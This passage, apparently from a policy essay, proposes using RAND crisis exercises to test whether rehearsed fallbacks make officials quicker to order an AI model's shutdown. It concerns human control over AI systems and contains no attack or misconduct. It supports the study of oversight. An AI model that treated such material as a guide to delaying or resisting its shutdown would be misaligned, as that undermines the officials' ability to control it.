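Researchers could also use RAND's exercises to test the central claim about dependence. They could give several groups the same crisis and tell half of them that hospitals and banks had rehearsed operating for a month without the model. If those groups ordered a shutdown sooner, and on weaker evidence, it would be the first direct sign that fallbacks make the shutdown power easier for officials to use. If they waited just as long, the main obstacle would be something else, perhaps uncertainty about the attacker or fear of being blamed.
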